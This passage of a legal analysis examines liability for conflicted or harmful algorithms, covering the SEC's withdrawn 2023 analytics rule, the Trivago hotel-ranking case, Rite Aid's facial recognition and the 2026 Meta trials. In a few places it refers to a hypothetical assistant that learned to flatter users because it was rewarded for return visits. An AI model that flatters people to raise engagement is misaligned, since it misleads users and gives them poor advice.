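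The SEC had also found the same omissions willful under section 207, reasoning that the owners had deliberately chosen the wording of their filings. The court disagreed, holding that the SEC had to show that at least one owner intended to leave the information out, and that merely negligent conduct cannot also be willful. It set aside the sanctions, which included $50,000 penalties for the firm and each owner, and told the SEC to reconsider them based on the negligence finding alone.

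That part of the ruling could help somewhat if a firm's robo-adviser has a conflict of interest. Deliberately releasing software that turns out to favor the firm is a little like deliberately filing a form that turns out to be incomplete, because neither act proves an intention to mislead. But the firm would still be subject to section 206(2). Rogers also rejected the owners' defense that their disclosures met industry standards, which technology companies might want to use too. She answered that common practice is relevant to what a reasonable adviser would do but does not settle it. A firm could therefore not escape liability merely by showing that its competitors also tuned their software on revenue and never tested the results.

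*Robare* does not settle how much an adviser must do to discover a conflict. If a firm puts its own revenue into the objective, it knows enough to see the conflict, and the case applies fairly directly. If the bias came from faulty data or a poorly chosen proxy, the SEC would have to argue that the firm was negligent in not looking for it, a reasonable extension of the case that the court did not make.

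### What the 2023 proposal would have required

The SEC tried to fill this gap with a rule requiring firms to look for conflicts of interest in their software. The commissioners voted three to two in July 2023 to propose it, according to *Danger, Does Not Compute* by the law firm DarrowEverett. The rule would have applied to investment advisers and broker-dealers, which carry out trades for customers.

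The proposal defined "covered technology" as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes." The SEC made the definition very broad so that it would last. It included large language models, but also a spreadsheet that used past market returns to recommend a mix of assets. The proposal applied only when a firm used the technology in dealing with investors, for example to manage their accounts or to send a phone notification that nudged them to trade. It did not cover a chatbot that only reset passwords or software that only routed orders.

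A conflict existed whenever the technology took an interest of the firm into consideration, however slightly. The firm then had three duties:

1. It had to evaluate each use of the technology, and each reasonably foreseeable use, to identify conflicts. This included testing before release, before any material change and periodically afterward.
2. It had to determine whether any conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
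3. If so, it had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect promptly after it found the problem, or reasonably should have found it.

The SEC suggested that a firm could check whether a simple model's calculation gave weight to the revenue each choice would bring the firm. For a complex model, staff who understood both the code and the firm's legal duties might read the source code and examine the data and the weights assigned to it. Firms could also build in features to explain the model's outputs, or run comparisons to isolate the influence of one factor. A firm that licensed software without access to its code could rely on detailed documentation, but its own testing would then be especially important.

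Suppose a program scores each fund as its value to the client plus a weight, w, times its value to the firm. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Fund | Value to client | Value to firm | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |

Any weight above zero is a conflict under the proposal, because the firm's interest is then part of the program's calculation. At a weight of 0.2, the program still recommends fund A, which is better for the client, so the firm would have nothing to correct for this pair of funds. Above one third, it recommends fund B, which puts the firm's interest ahead of the client's. The firm could eliminate the conflict by setting the weight to zero, or neutralize it by preventing the program from choosing a fund that is worth less to the client. Disclosure alone would not satisfy the duty, although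 it is usually enough under the Advisers Act.

The SEC's concern did not depend on anyone's intent. It warned that an algorithm might drift toward investments that were more profitable for the firm. It also described a program that uses old, higher prices for other companies' funds and current, lower prices for the firm's own. The program would favor the firm's funds even if nobody had designed it to, and the SEC regarded this as a conflict too. This example fits the proposal's definition awkwardly, because a program working from stale prices does not obviously take the firm's interest into consideration. Searching the code for a revenue term would not reveal the problem, because w, the weight on revenue, would be zero. Finding it would require checking the program's recommendations or the data behind them.

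The phrase "reasonably should have" made the duty to correct a conflict resemble negligence, and the duty to test made that standard much harder to avoid, because a firm that had run no tests could not plausibly say it had no way of knowing. The SEC asked for comments on a more forgiving standard, such as actual knowledge or recklessness. Either would have favored firms that avoided looking for conflicts, though the separate duty to test would have limited that advantage. Firms would also have had to keep records comparing each technology's intended use with its actual use and outcome, which are similar to the evidence a court would want about an unplanned conflict.

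### Objections and replies

Six trade groups, among them the Insured Retirement Institute and the American Securities Association, warned that the rule would push firms from brokerage toward advisory services. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* quotes the objection that "almost all small investors get their advice through the brokerage model." If compliance costs led brokers to drop small customers, some of the people the rule was meant to protect would get no advice. The SEC had tried to limit those costs by allowing simple checks for simple tools and requiring correction only where the firm's interest came ahead of the investor's. Even so, a rule that reached ordinary spreadsheets would have made many firms document and test tools that posed little danger.

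Other critics thought disclosure was enough. In 2021, when the SEC was gathering views on digital trading features, the trading app Robinhood had told the agency that conflicts were nothing new and that investors could navigate them if firms disclosed them adequately. The SEC doubted that investors could understand complex technologies and the resulting conflicts. But even under a rule that required only disclosure, firms would have to test their software to find unplanned conflicts before they could disclose them.

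Supporters of regulation had also written to the SEC in 2021. Pace University reported that many people it surveyed believed features such as notifications and lists of fast-moving stocks had influenced their decisions. The association of state securities regulators recommended that guidance focus on how technologies affect investors' behavior rather than on particular features. That approach suits optimized software because tuning can produce a harmful nudge that isn't on any list of forbidden features.

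The proposal was hardest on firms using models that nobody can fully explain. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might be unable to tell which of a language model's millions of data points involved the firm's own interests, and said that firms using such "black boxes" would probably fail to comply unless they modified the models. But it allowed that a firm might be able to show that any conflict had not put the firm's interests first, even if it could not tell whether a conflict existed. A rule based on such evidence would have been easier to defend, because a firm can measure whether a model steers clients toward the firm's products without knowing how the model works.

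Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023), who voted against the proposal, also objected to how the SEC was making rules. He criticized the idea that a vague reference in a request for comment gives the public enough notice of what a final rule may contain. His complaint had some merit here, because the SEC was asking about matters as basic as the definition of the technology and the standard of fault.

### The withdrawal and the rules that remain

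The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 17, 2025, along with others from the same period. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the SEC does not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would begin with a new proposal. The SEC did not say whether it agreed with the critics.

Firms therefore have no general duty to test their software for conflicts as the proposal would have required, but the older law still applies. An investment adviser must eliminate its conflicts or disclose them fully and fairly, and under section 206(2) a negligent failure to disclose is enough for liability. This duty is wider in one respect than the proposed duty to correct, because it covers any interest that might sway the adviser's advice, even if the advice doesn't place the firm's interest ahead of the client's. Broker-dealers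 making recommendations to retail customers are subject to Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule with its own requirements on conflicts.

The SEC could still bring a case over an unplanned conflict by arguing that a careful adviser would have tested for it. The withdrawn proposal might help the SEC, because it publicly described how drift and skewed data can make a program work against investors' interests, and after 2023 an adviser can hardly call such problems unforeseeable. The adviser would answer that the SEC considered requiring tests and then decided not to. That answer would make the case harder to win, but its force is limited because negligence depends on what a reasonable adviser would do and not only on what a specific rule requires.

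The withdrawal matters most for trading apps whose customers choose their own investments. The SEC had meant the rule to cover notifications and game-like prompts that fall short of a recommendation, which Regulation Best Interest does not cover. If an app learns that a prompt makes customers trade more often, and so earns more from them, they are protected mainly by general rules against fraud and misleading communications, not by the duties an adviser owes its clients.

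## Trivago's hotel ranking: misleading consumers without meaning to

Consumer law protects people even when a firm owes them no loyalty. It applies to almost everyone who sells to the public, and it forbids firms to mislead their customers, even unintentionally. In an Australian case about hotel prices, a court applied this rule to a ranking algorithm without needing to know much about what anyone intended.

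### How the formula combined prices with fees

The German company Trivago compares the prices that booking sites such as Expedia and Booking.com charge for hotel rooms. Its television advertisements told Australians that they could easily "find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its website displayed one offer in large green type with a green "View Deal" button. Other offers appeared in smaller type or behind a link. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, even if the user booked nothing. These fees were Trivago's main source of revenue, and booking sites competed for the green position partly by bidding higher fees.

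In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia described the program that picked the green offer. The program gave every offer a composite score and chose the one with the highest. The inputs that mattered most were the price of the room, the fee, and a number that scaled the fee up or down. Trivago had said this number reflected the quality of the booking site's web page but never proved it in court. The score did not account for anything else about the offer, such as free breakfast or free cancellation. The program also dropped any offer whose fee fell below a minimum, so the cheapest room might not appear at all.

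The real weights are confidential, but an invented formula can show the effect. Suppose the program scores each offer as 300, minus the price, plus five times the fee.

| Booking site | Room price | Fee per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $1 | 105 |
| B | $203 | $3 | 112 |
| C | $230 | $4 | 90 |

Site B wins the green position although its room costs $3 more than site A's. Site C pays the highest fee but loses because its price is too far above the others.

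### How much the fee counted

Two computer science experts studied Trivago's data for three dates and four cities and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Mr. Bajanov was the witness for the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which brought the case. He trained a model to predict which offer had won each listing, and found that the relative importance of the fee was 53% to 59% and that of the price about 1%. Professor Parkes, Trivago's witness, changed the inputs to the actual formula to see when the winner changed. He put the relative importance of the price at 45.5% to 60% and that of the fee at 33.8% to 44.8%.

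Both could be right, because they were answering different questions. In the invented example, site B would lose if it raised its price by $10, so price has a large effect in the formula. But if the serious contenders all charge about the same, the fee will usually decide which one wins, and a study of past winners alone will mostly show the effect of the fee. Parkes compared this to apartments in his neighborhood, which rent for similar amounts because nobody visits an overpriced one. A study of which apartments people chose might make natural light look more important than rent.

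The fee was a very significant factor under either method, so the judge sensibly did not choose between them. Parkes's method better shows what a formula rewards, and Bajanov's better shows what decided the results that users saw. A company defending its ranking will prefer whichever method gives the smaller figure for the fee's influence.

The experts agreed on the results. In 66.8% of listings, the green offer was more expensive than the cheapest offer. Most of the differences were small. The green offer matched the lowest price or came within 1% of it in 63.1% of listings, but in roughly 12% it cost over 10% more. When the green offer was not the cheapest, its booking site was paying a higher fee than the site with the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

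### Why the display was unlawful

Australian law forbids conduct that is misleading or likely to mislead. A court asks what the conduct would convey to an ordinary or reasonable consumer, and then whether that message was true. The regulator does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone, or even that anyone was deceived.

Trivago admitted that its early advertising had misleadingly promised the cheapest price, but it disputed what the green offer conveyed. The judge held that users would understand from the offer's color, size and surrounding space that it was either the cheapest or better in some other way. From October 2017, an explanatory note appeared if a user moved the mouse over a particular button. It mentioned "compensation" from booking sites, without stating that Trivago received the money or how much it affected the ranking. The judge found the note too opaque to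 correct the impression.

Trivago also argued that the fee was a good proxy for quality, because a booking site with an attractive offer turns more clicks into bookings and can afford to pay more for each click. Parkes compared 85 pairs of offers and found that where the extras differed significantly, the green offer had the better ones. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid. A site might bid more because it earned a larger margin on each room, which does not benefit the guest. Parkes also had not put a value on the extras, and his comparison left out the offers that the program had dropped for paying too little.

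In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia upheld the decision on appeal. They observed that Trivago knew best how its algorithm worked but had called none of its employees to testify. A firm that defends a proxy objective in court will need data showing that the proxy tracks what customers want, because an economic argument that it should do so is unlikely to be enough.

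### What Trivago intended and what it paid

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its website, advertising and algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental". He made no further finding about the company's state of mind. He doubted that the evidence could prove the ACCC's submissions on that point, and he could not tell how far senior managers were involved. The appeal judges had earlier been more suspicious, finding it hard not to conclude that Trivago had chosen unclear language to avoid telling consumers how important the fee was.

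Trivago chose to include the fee in the formula, set a minimum fee and display one offer in green. Nobody at Trivago chose the 66.8% figure, which also depended on what many booking sites charged and bid. If those sites had all bid about the same, the same formula would have put more expensive rooms on top much less often. The court did not have to decide whether Trivago had expected how often more expensive rooms would appear on top, because the green display was misleading either way.

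The ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, said in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* that rankings depended "primarily" on which sites would pay the most. The appeal judges held that the regulator could win without proving that the fee was the main factor in the ranking.

Trivago also had ample warning before it stopped. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, the regulator sued in August 2018. The website became less misleading over time, but the court found that the green offer still conveyed the same false message when the trial ended in September 2019. If the ACCC had needed to prove that Trivago knew it was misleading consumers, that last year would probably have been the easiest to prove. The earliest period drew the largest penalty, however, because the advertising was most misleading then.

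Users clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. After allowing for cancellations, the judge put their loss at about 30 million Australian dollars. If about 3% of those clicks led to bookings, as Trivago's partial records suggest, the average loss was about $18 per booking, including cancelled bookings. Trivago earned about $53 million more in fees than it would have if the same users had clicked on the cheapest offers. It argued that its real benefit was only about $1.7 million, because it spent most of its revenue on advertising and had a profit margin of 3.25%. The judge replied that the advertising had brought in more customers, so at least a large part of the revenue was a benefit.

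The judge set the penalty at $44.7 million. Trivago had proposed no more than $15 million, and the ACCC at least $90 million. He also banned Trivago for five years from falsely presenting an offer shown in green as the cheapest or most attractive. The ban did not cover the ranking formula, so Trivago could still rank hotels partly by what it earned, as long as it was honest about doing so. A rule against misleading people can make a firm disclose a conflict of interest, but it may not make the firm remove the conflict.

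### A one-digit mistake in Hungary

Trivago's conduct was systematic and profitable, whereas *UPC Magyarország* (2015), also about misleading consumers, came before the Court of Justice of the European Union because of a single wrong date. A Mr. Szabó wanted to cancel his cable television when the period he had paid for ended, and he asked his provider, UPC, when that was. UPC told him 10 February 2011, but the right date was 10 January. He cancelled from the later date, and UPC charged him 5,243 forints, less than €20, for service he no longer wanted.

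Hungary's consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine, reasoning that a clerical error affecting one customer was not a "practice" and that UPC had not intended to mislead him. Hungary's supreme court asked the EU court how to read the EU directive on unfair commercial practices.

The EU court held that the error was a misleading commercial practice. It called the absence of intent "entirely irrelevant", because the directive allows authorities to stop such practices without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. False information is enough if it is likely to change a customer's decision, whether or not the trader took professional care. It also made no difference that Mr. Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

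The court reasoned that even a single customer needs protection because people can rarely prove that a firm treated others the same way. That reason applies even more strongly to software that gives each user a different answer. But the ruling is far-reaching for such a small mistake, and the court could have decided otherwise. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* notes that the court departed from the opinion of Advocate General Wahl, the independent adviser who had considered the case before it ruled.

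The ruling is less useful when software harms people without deceiving them. The assistant that learned to flatter might give poor advice without making any false claim about itself. If a practice is neither misleading nor aggressive, the directive's general test requires a breach of professional diligence, which is close to negligence because it means failing to show the skill and care that customers may reasonably expect.

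### Deception and unfairness in American law

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Most states have similar laws, and some have used theirs against Meta.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Like the Australian rule, this test does not require intent. Trivago's green offers would probably count as deceptive under it.

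A practice can be unfair even if the firm has told no lies. Congress wrote the test into the Act in 1994, and it has three parts:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial, so a loss of $20 on each of a million hotel bookings would qualify. But under FTC policy since 1980, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. That would make a case about the flattering assistant harder unless its advice also cost people money or damaged their health.

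### Rite Aid's false matches

Unfairness is a suitable legal claim when a system harms people and nobody wanted the harm. Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The software compared everyone who entered a store against a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

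False matches did nothing to stop theft and could lose the store customers, yet the FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that the system produced thousands of them. One watchlist photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores around the country. Another, added in the Bronx, set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% in or near Los Angeles. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations.

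Employees followed people, accused them in front of their families and stopped some of them from buying medicine, so the injury went beyond embarrassment. Shoppers could hardly have avoided it, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

In its complaint, the FTC asserts in one sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. Preventing theft is a real benefit, and a full trial would have had to consider it. But Rite Aid could have kept much of that benefit with fewer false matches by testing the software, rejecting blurry photographs and training its staff. The comparison should be between the harm and whatever the firm would have lost by taking those precautions, and on the facts alleged that comparison strongly favors the FTC.

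Although the unfairness test does not mention fault, most of the complaint reads like a negligence claim. It alleges that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm. The company had not asked its first supplier for evidence of accuracy, and the contract disclaimed all responsibility for mistaken identifications. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid also trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", which put the number of enrollments ahead of the quality of the photographs that accurate matching depended on.

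The complaint also relies heavily on notice. Rite Aid soon learned that the system was making false matches. It later bought software that let employees mark an alert as a "bad match", but it did not require them to record outcomes, and they recorded none for about two-thirds of alerts. Rite Aid therefore could not work out how often the system was wrong. This failure helped the FTC's unfairness case, though it might have helped Rite Aid under a rule that required actual knowledge of the error rate.

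### Orders to delete images and models

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order is a Warning to Companies*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. EPIC lawyer Ben Winters called the deletion "the right decision" in the group's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*.

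The FTC had imposed this remedy before. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from the photos of users it had allegedly misled. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

Deleting a model is much like disgorgement. A firm that deleted its training data but kept the model would keep most of what it had gained from the data. An order to delete both removes that advantage without requiring anyone to calculate what each person lost.

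Deletion works best when the firm should not have had the data, and is less suited to a system with a bad objective. If a court ordered the maker of the flattering assistant to delete its model, the firm could train another on lawfully obtained data, reward return visits again and end up with the same flattery. An order that barred the firm from using that reward and required regular tests of the advice would address the cause and let users keep whatever was good about the product. In cases like Rite Aid's, an order to delete algorithms developed from a store's images would also not obviously cover a supplier's model trained entirely on other faces.

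### Whether these rules punish honest mistakes

A firm that makes an honest mistake may feel that it is being treated like a liar. Consumer law partly addresses this concern by limiting which mistakes count. In Australia, a display must be likely to lead a reasonable consumer into error, and merely confusing people or making them wonder is not enough. The American unfairness test requires substantial injury. The EU rule has a much lower threshold, as the UPC case shows, but the false information must still be likely to affect a customer's decision.

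Some of these rules protect careful firms more because they weigh harm against benefits. A store that tested its cameras, trained its staff and still made an occasional false match would have a good defense to a claim of unfairness. Trivago had no such defense. Justice Moshinsky excluded as irrelevant its economist's proposed testimony that the fees increased competition among booking sites. Under the American unfairness test, a court would have considered benefits to competition. The difference in treatment is defensible, because a firm can usually stop misleading people by changing what it tells them, without giving up the useful part of its product.

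Intent often becomes relevant again when a court or regulator decides what the firm must pay. The EU court said national authorities could then consider whether the practice was intentional, how often it happened and how much harm it did. In Australia, the usual factors include whether the firm acted deliberately and whether it had a culture of obeying the law. In the United States, the FTC generally cannot collect a penalty for a first violation of section 5 alone. To recover consumers' money for such a violation, it has usually had to show, since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

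These limits do not fully answer the objection. Trivago had to pay many times the profit it admitted to, although the judge never decided whether it had meant to mislead anyone. He justified the amount as a deterrent, since a penalty of $15 million would have looked like an acceptable cost of doing business. That reasoning is convincing for Trivago, which could have checked its claim far more easily than its customers could, because it wrote the advertisements, owned the formula and held the data showing how often the green offer was not the cheapest. The reasoning would be weaker against a firm that had looked carefully for a problem and missed it, and a court that wants firms to keep looking should give such a firm a much smaller penalty.

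## Meta and YouTube on trial in 2026: engagement features and harm to children

In 2026, American courts heard claims that software tuned to hold people's attention had deprived children of sleep, damaged their mental health and introduced some of them to sexual predators. Juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days in March, and the California jury also found against Google, which owns YouTube. In August a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change several features, but did not order changes to the algorithms he blamed for much of the harm.

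### How recommendations connected children with predators

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. A jury heard the claim that Meta had misled young users about its platforms, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the state's First Judicial District Court then tried the nuisance claim without a jury. In his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that Meta's systems recommended children's accounts to predators, and predators' accounts to children, if the systems predicted this would lead to engagement.

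A recommendation system uses what each person has followed and viewed to estimate how likely that person is to respond to other accounts. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the system can recommend either of two accounts.

| Account | Chance that a typical adult responds | Chance that an adult who follows many children responds |
|---|---|---|
| A cooking page | 6% | 2% |
| A 14-year-old's account | 1% | 9% |

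The system uses each adult's history to recommend a cooking page to one and a child's account to another, without needing a category for predators. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", and that this was also true for men interested in little girls.

In June 2019, Meta's staff tested what happened to users who followed minors' accounts. They found that Instagram recommended similar accounts to these users and showed them photos of teenagers. According to the internal document describing the test, "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that violated company rules.

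The 26% figure would be more informative if the judgment also gave the figure for ordinary adults, because teenagers make up a good part of Instagram's users and some would appear in anyone's recommendations. But the 2019 test supports the judge's explanation of how the matches arose. He was confident enough in that explanation to exclude WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from his orders because it does not recommend people or content.

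### Other objectives that Meta could have chosen

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and expert witness on social media algorithms, explained that Meta used engagement as a goal for teenagers as well as adults. In a 2023 research presentation, Meta's staff wrote that ranking for teens was "especially driven by engagement terms". They also wrote that teens had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, using the industry's term for exposure to harmful content and behavior.

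Narayanan told the court that Meta could optimize for educational goals or give more weight to safety and well-being. He said it could also ask users more often what they value, rely less on impulsive signals such as clicks, and measure the effects of a change over a long period. He had found that Meta commonly ran short experiments, which are likely to detect an extra ten minutes of use but miss sleep lost over a year.

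His evidence made it harder for Meta to present the harm as an unavoidable result of having a feed. It was less useful for assessing the drawbacks of the alternatives. The judgment contains no estimate of how much engagement Meta would lose by adopting them or how much harm they would prevent. Biedscheid accepted that the platforms had value because they help people keep in touch with their families, help small businesses find customers, and let members of marginalized groups meet when they have no safe place to do so offline.

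### Internal research as proof of knowledge

Some of the documents in the New Mexico case show that Meta knew its features kept teenagers on the platform. In a May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", staff drew arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". They described approval as a huge reward for teens and interactions as Instagram's "currency".

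The state also needed documents about harm, because a company can know all this and still believe that teenagers are enjoying themselves. In a 2018 internal report, staff called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". "Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of the company's studies and warned that teenagers were "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight was still developing. In August 2022, researchers at Meta reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. About 7.4% used it at hours when doing so would make most people lose sleep.

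Findings like these give other companies one more reason not to measure harm. Biedscheid's order weakens that reason a little by requiring Meta to keep giving outside researchers access to its data. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers and projects qualify. But outside researchers cannot replace Meta's own experiments, because only Meta can change a feature for half of its users and measure the effect on them.

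### Why the jury counted 75,000 violations

The jury decided whether Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or concealing the risks. This law is more lenient than the Australian law that Trivago broke. It covers misleading statements that a firm makes knowingly, although New Mexico courts treat a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned through reasonable diligence. The state can collect civil penalties only for willful violations.

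Meta could point to the reports it publishes on how much content breaks its rules. Biedscheid later found them inadequate, partly because users could hardly locate them. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, also explained that the reports measured Meta's success by what its own systems detected, so a platform that detected very little would look very safe.

To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. They estimated 75,000. For comparison, about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in an average month between 2018 and 2024. The jurors chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

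Under this method, the penalty grows with the number of people misled. A platform that misleads 75,000 teenagers owes thousands of times as much as a shop that misleads 20 with the same words, which would owe at most $100,000. New Mexico has since won a far larger penalty from Meta in a separate case. A judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

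### The polluting factory

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. New Mexico courts had applied public nuisance law to a smoky junkyard and to a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater. Like the FTC's unfairness test, nuisance law addresses harm, but it protects the whole community as well as a firm's customers. California has since brought a nuisance claim against an AI developer, OpenAI.

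Meta argued that its platforms were private services and that any injuries were private too. Biedscheid replied that the effects had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. School officials testified that students could not stop checking Instagram in class, and a child psychiatrist described suicidal children sleeping in hospital corridors until a bed became free. A police commander said that most of the child exploitation reports he received from Meta were "junk tips". Officers needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of Meta's reports, because no human at the company had looked at them first.

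Meta itself compared its platforms to a factory polluting the air. It argued that a court could order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the damage, but could not close the factory, obstruct production or make the owner pay for illnesses that the smoke had not caused. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it both for and against Meta. In the comparison, the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were the pollution.

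The comparison with factory pollution works well for harm that nobody intended. Factory owners don't want smoke, but that doesn't entitle them to keep producing it. The comparison works less well when a court has to choose a remedy. A factory can often put a filter on its chimney and go on making the same goods, but the same calculation produces both the recommendations that harm a child and the ones the child enjoys.

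Of the $567 million fund, $420 million is for treating young people and $90 million is for screening them. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would treat harm that did not yet exist. He also reduced the amount to reflect other companies' share of the harm and refused to pay for new hospitals or clinics. No New Mexico court had created such a fund before, so he relied on rulings from elsewhere, including a California case in which makers of lead paint had to pay for its removal. The sum depends on what it costs to undo the damage, not on what Meta earned from causing it, so it could be much more or much less than a court would take from a disloyal fiduciary.

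### What "knowingly" added

New Mexico has two versions of public nuisance. The common-law version, which judges developed, does not require knowledge. The statute applies only to someone who "knowingly" creates, performs or maintains a nuisance without lawful authority. Biedscheid held Meta liable under both.

The word "maintains" could matter for optimized software. If a company keeps running a recommendation system unchanged after staff report that it introduces predators to children, the company is knowingly maintaining the nuisance on any natural reading of the statute, even if the company was innocent at the start.

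Biedscheid found that Meta had knowingly tuned its platforms for engagement, "including in ways that are harmful to teenagers", but he did not specify what Meta had to know. The finding could mean that Meta knew it was maximizing engagement or that it knew this was harming teenagers. He had evidence of both, so he did not need to choose. The choice would decide a case against a company that had tuned for engagement and seen no sign of harm. The second reading is fairer, because under the first, every company with an engagement objective would meet the knowledge requirement as soon as it launched its product.

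Proving knowledge did not bring the state more money on this claim, because the statute allows only abatement, meaning orders to end a nuisance and repair its effects. Common-law nuisance is easier to prove, and New Mexico courts have sometimes awarded punitive damages for it, so losing a common-law claim can cost a firm more. Firms that are not at fault still have some protection, because the interference must be unreasonable and a court will order changes only to address harm that is already happening or is highly probable. A remote possibility that a model will cause harm would not be enough.

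### Whether Section 230 protects a recommendation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. It has blocked most lawsuits over harmful posts. New Mexico therefore based its nuisance claim on the features and algorithms that Meta built.

Biedscheid found no binding precedent and followed three decisions from other courts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after a fatal high-speed crash. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo, and it rewarded users for achievements it did not disclose. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from the predictable results of that design. In a 2025 case against TikTok, Nevada's highest court held that a claim about addictive features rested on a duty to provide a reasonably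 safe app, not on a failure to remove videos.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who accidentally hanged herself while attempting the challenge. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's expression.

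Other courts have disagreed, though Biedscheid did not discuss their decisions. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's engagement-driven algorithm had helped radicalize the killer. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that arranging and sorting posts is part of what publishers do, even when an algorithm does it. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket, a New York appeals court ruled three to two for the platforms. The majority added that if a recommendation counted as a platform's own speech, the First Amendment would protect it. The facts in New Mexico are closer still to those of an older case, *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 covered Facebook's suggestions of new friends.

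Snap's filter is the easiest of these cases because it could encourage reckless driving even if no other user had ever posted anything. A notification that wakes a child at 2 a.m. is similar, because it does harm whatever the message is about. Feeds are harder, because endless scrolling keeps people awake only if there is something they want to see, and that usually comes from other users. The platforms can fairly say that a claim about the feed is partly a claim about its contents. The plaintiffs can fairly answer that Congress protected companies from liability for other people's words, but that the platform alone decided to show a particular child's account to a particular man.

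*Anderson* is risky for plaintiffs because it gets around Section 230 by treating a platform's recommendations as the platform's own speech, which lets platforms raise the First Amendment defense that succeeded in *Patterson*. The U.S. Supreme Court left plaintiffs a possible answer to that defense in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated a platform's curation under its own content standards as expression, but said it was not dealing with algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. A feed tuned purely on engagement is close to that description. A company can argue both that nobody chose the harmful recommendations and that they express its views, since an editor can publish something carelessly, but each argument may make the other less convincing.

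### Orders that left the algorithm's objective alone

The same legal questions came back when Biedscheid had to choose a remedy, and this time Meta won most of them.

| Feature | Order for New Mexico users under 18 | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a minor's account to an adult with no connection to the minor | Banned | These recommendations cause the most significant harm from exploitation |
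| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as security alerts | They have little connection with content |
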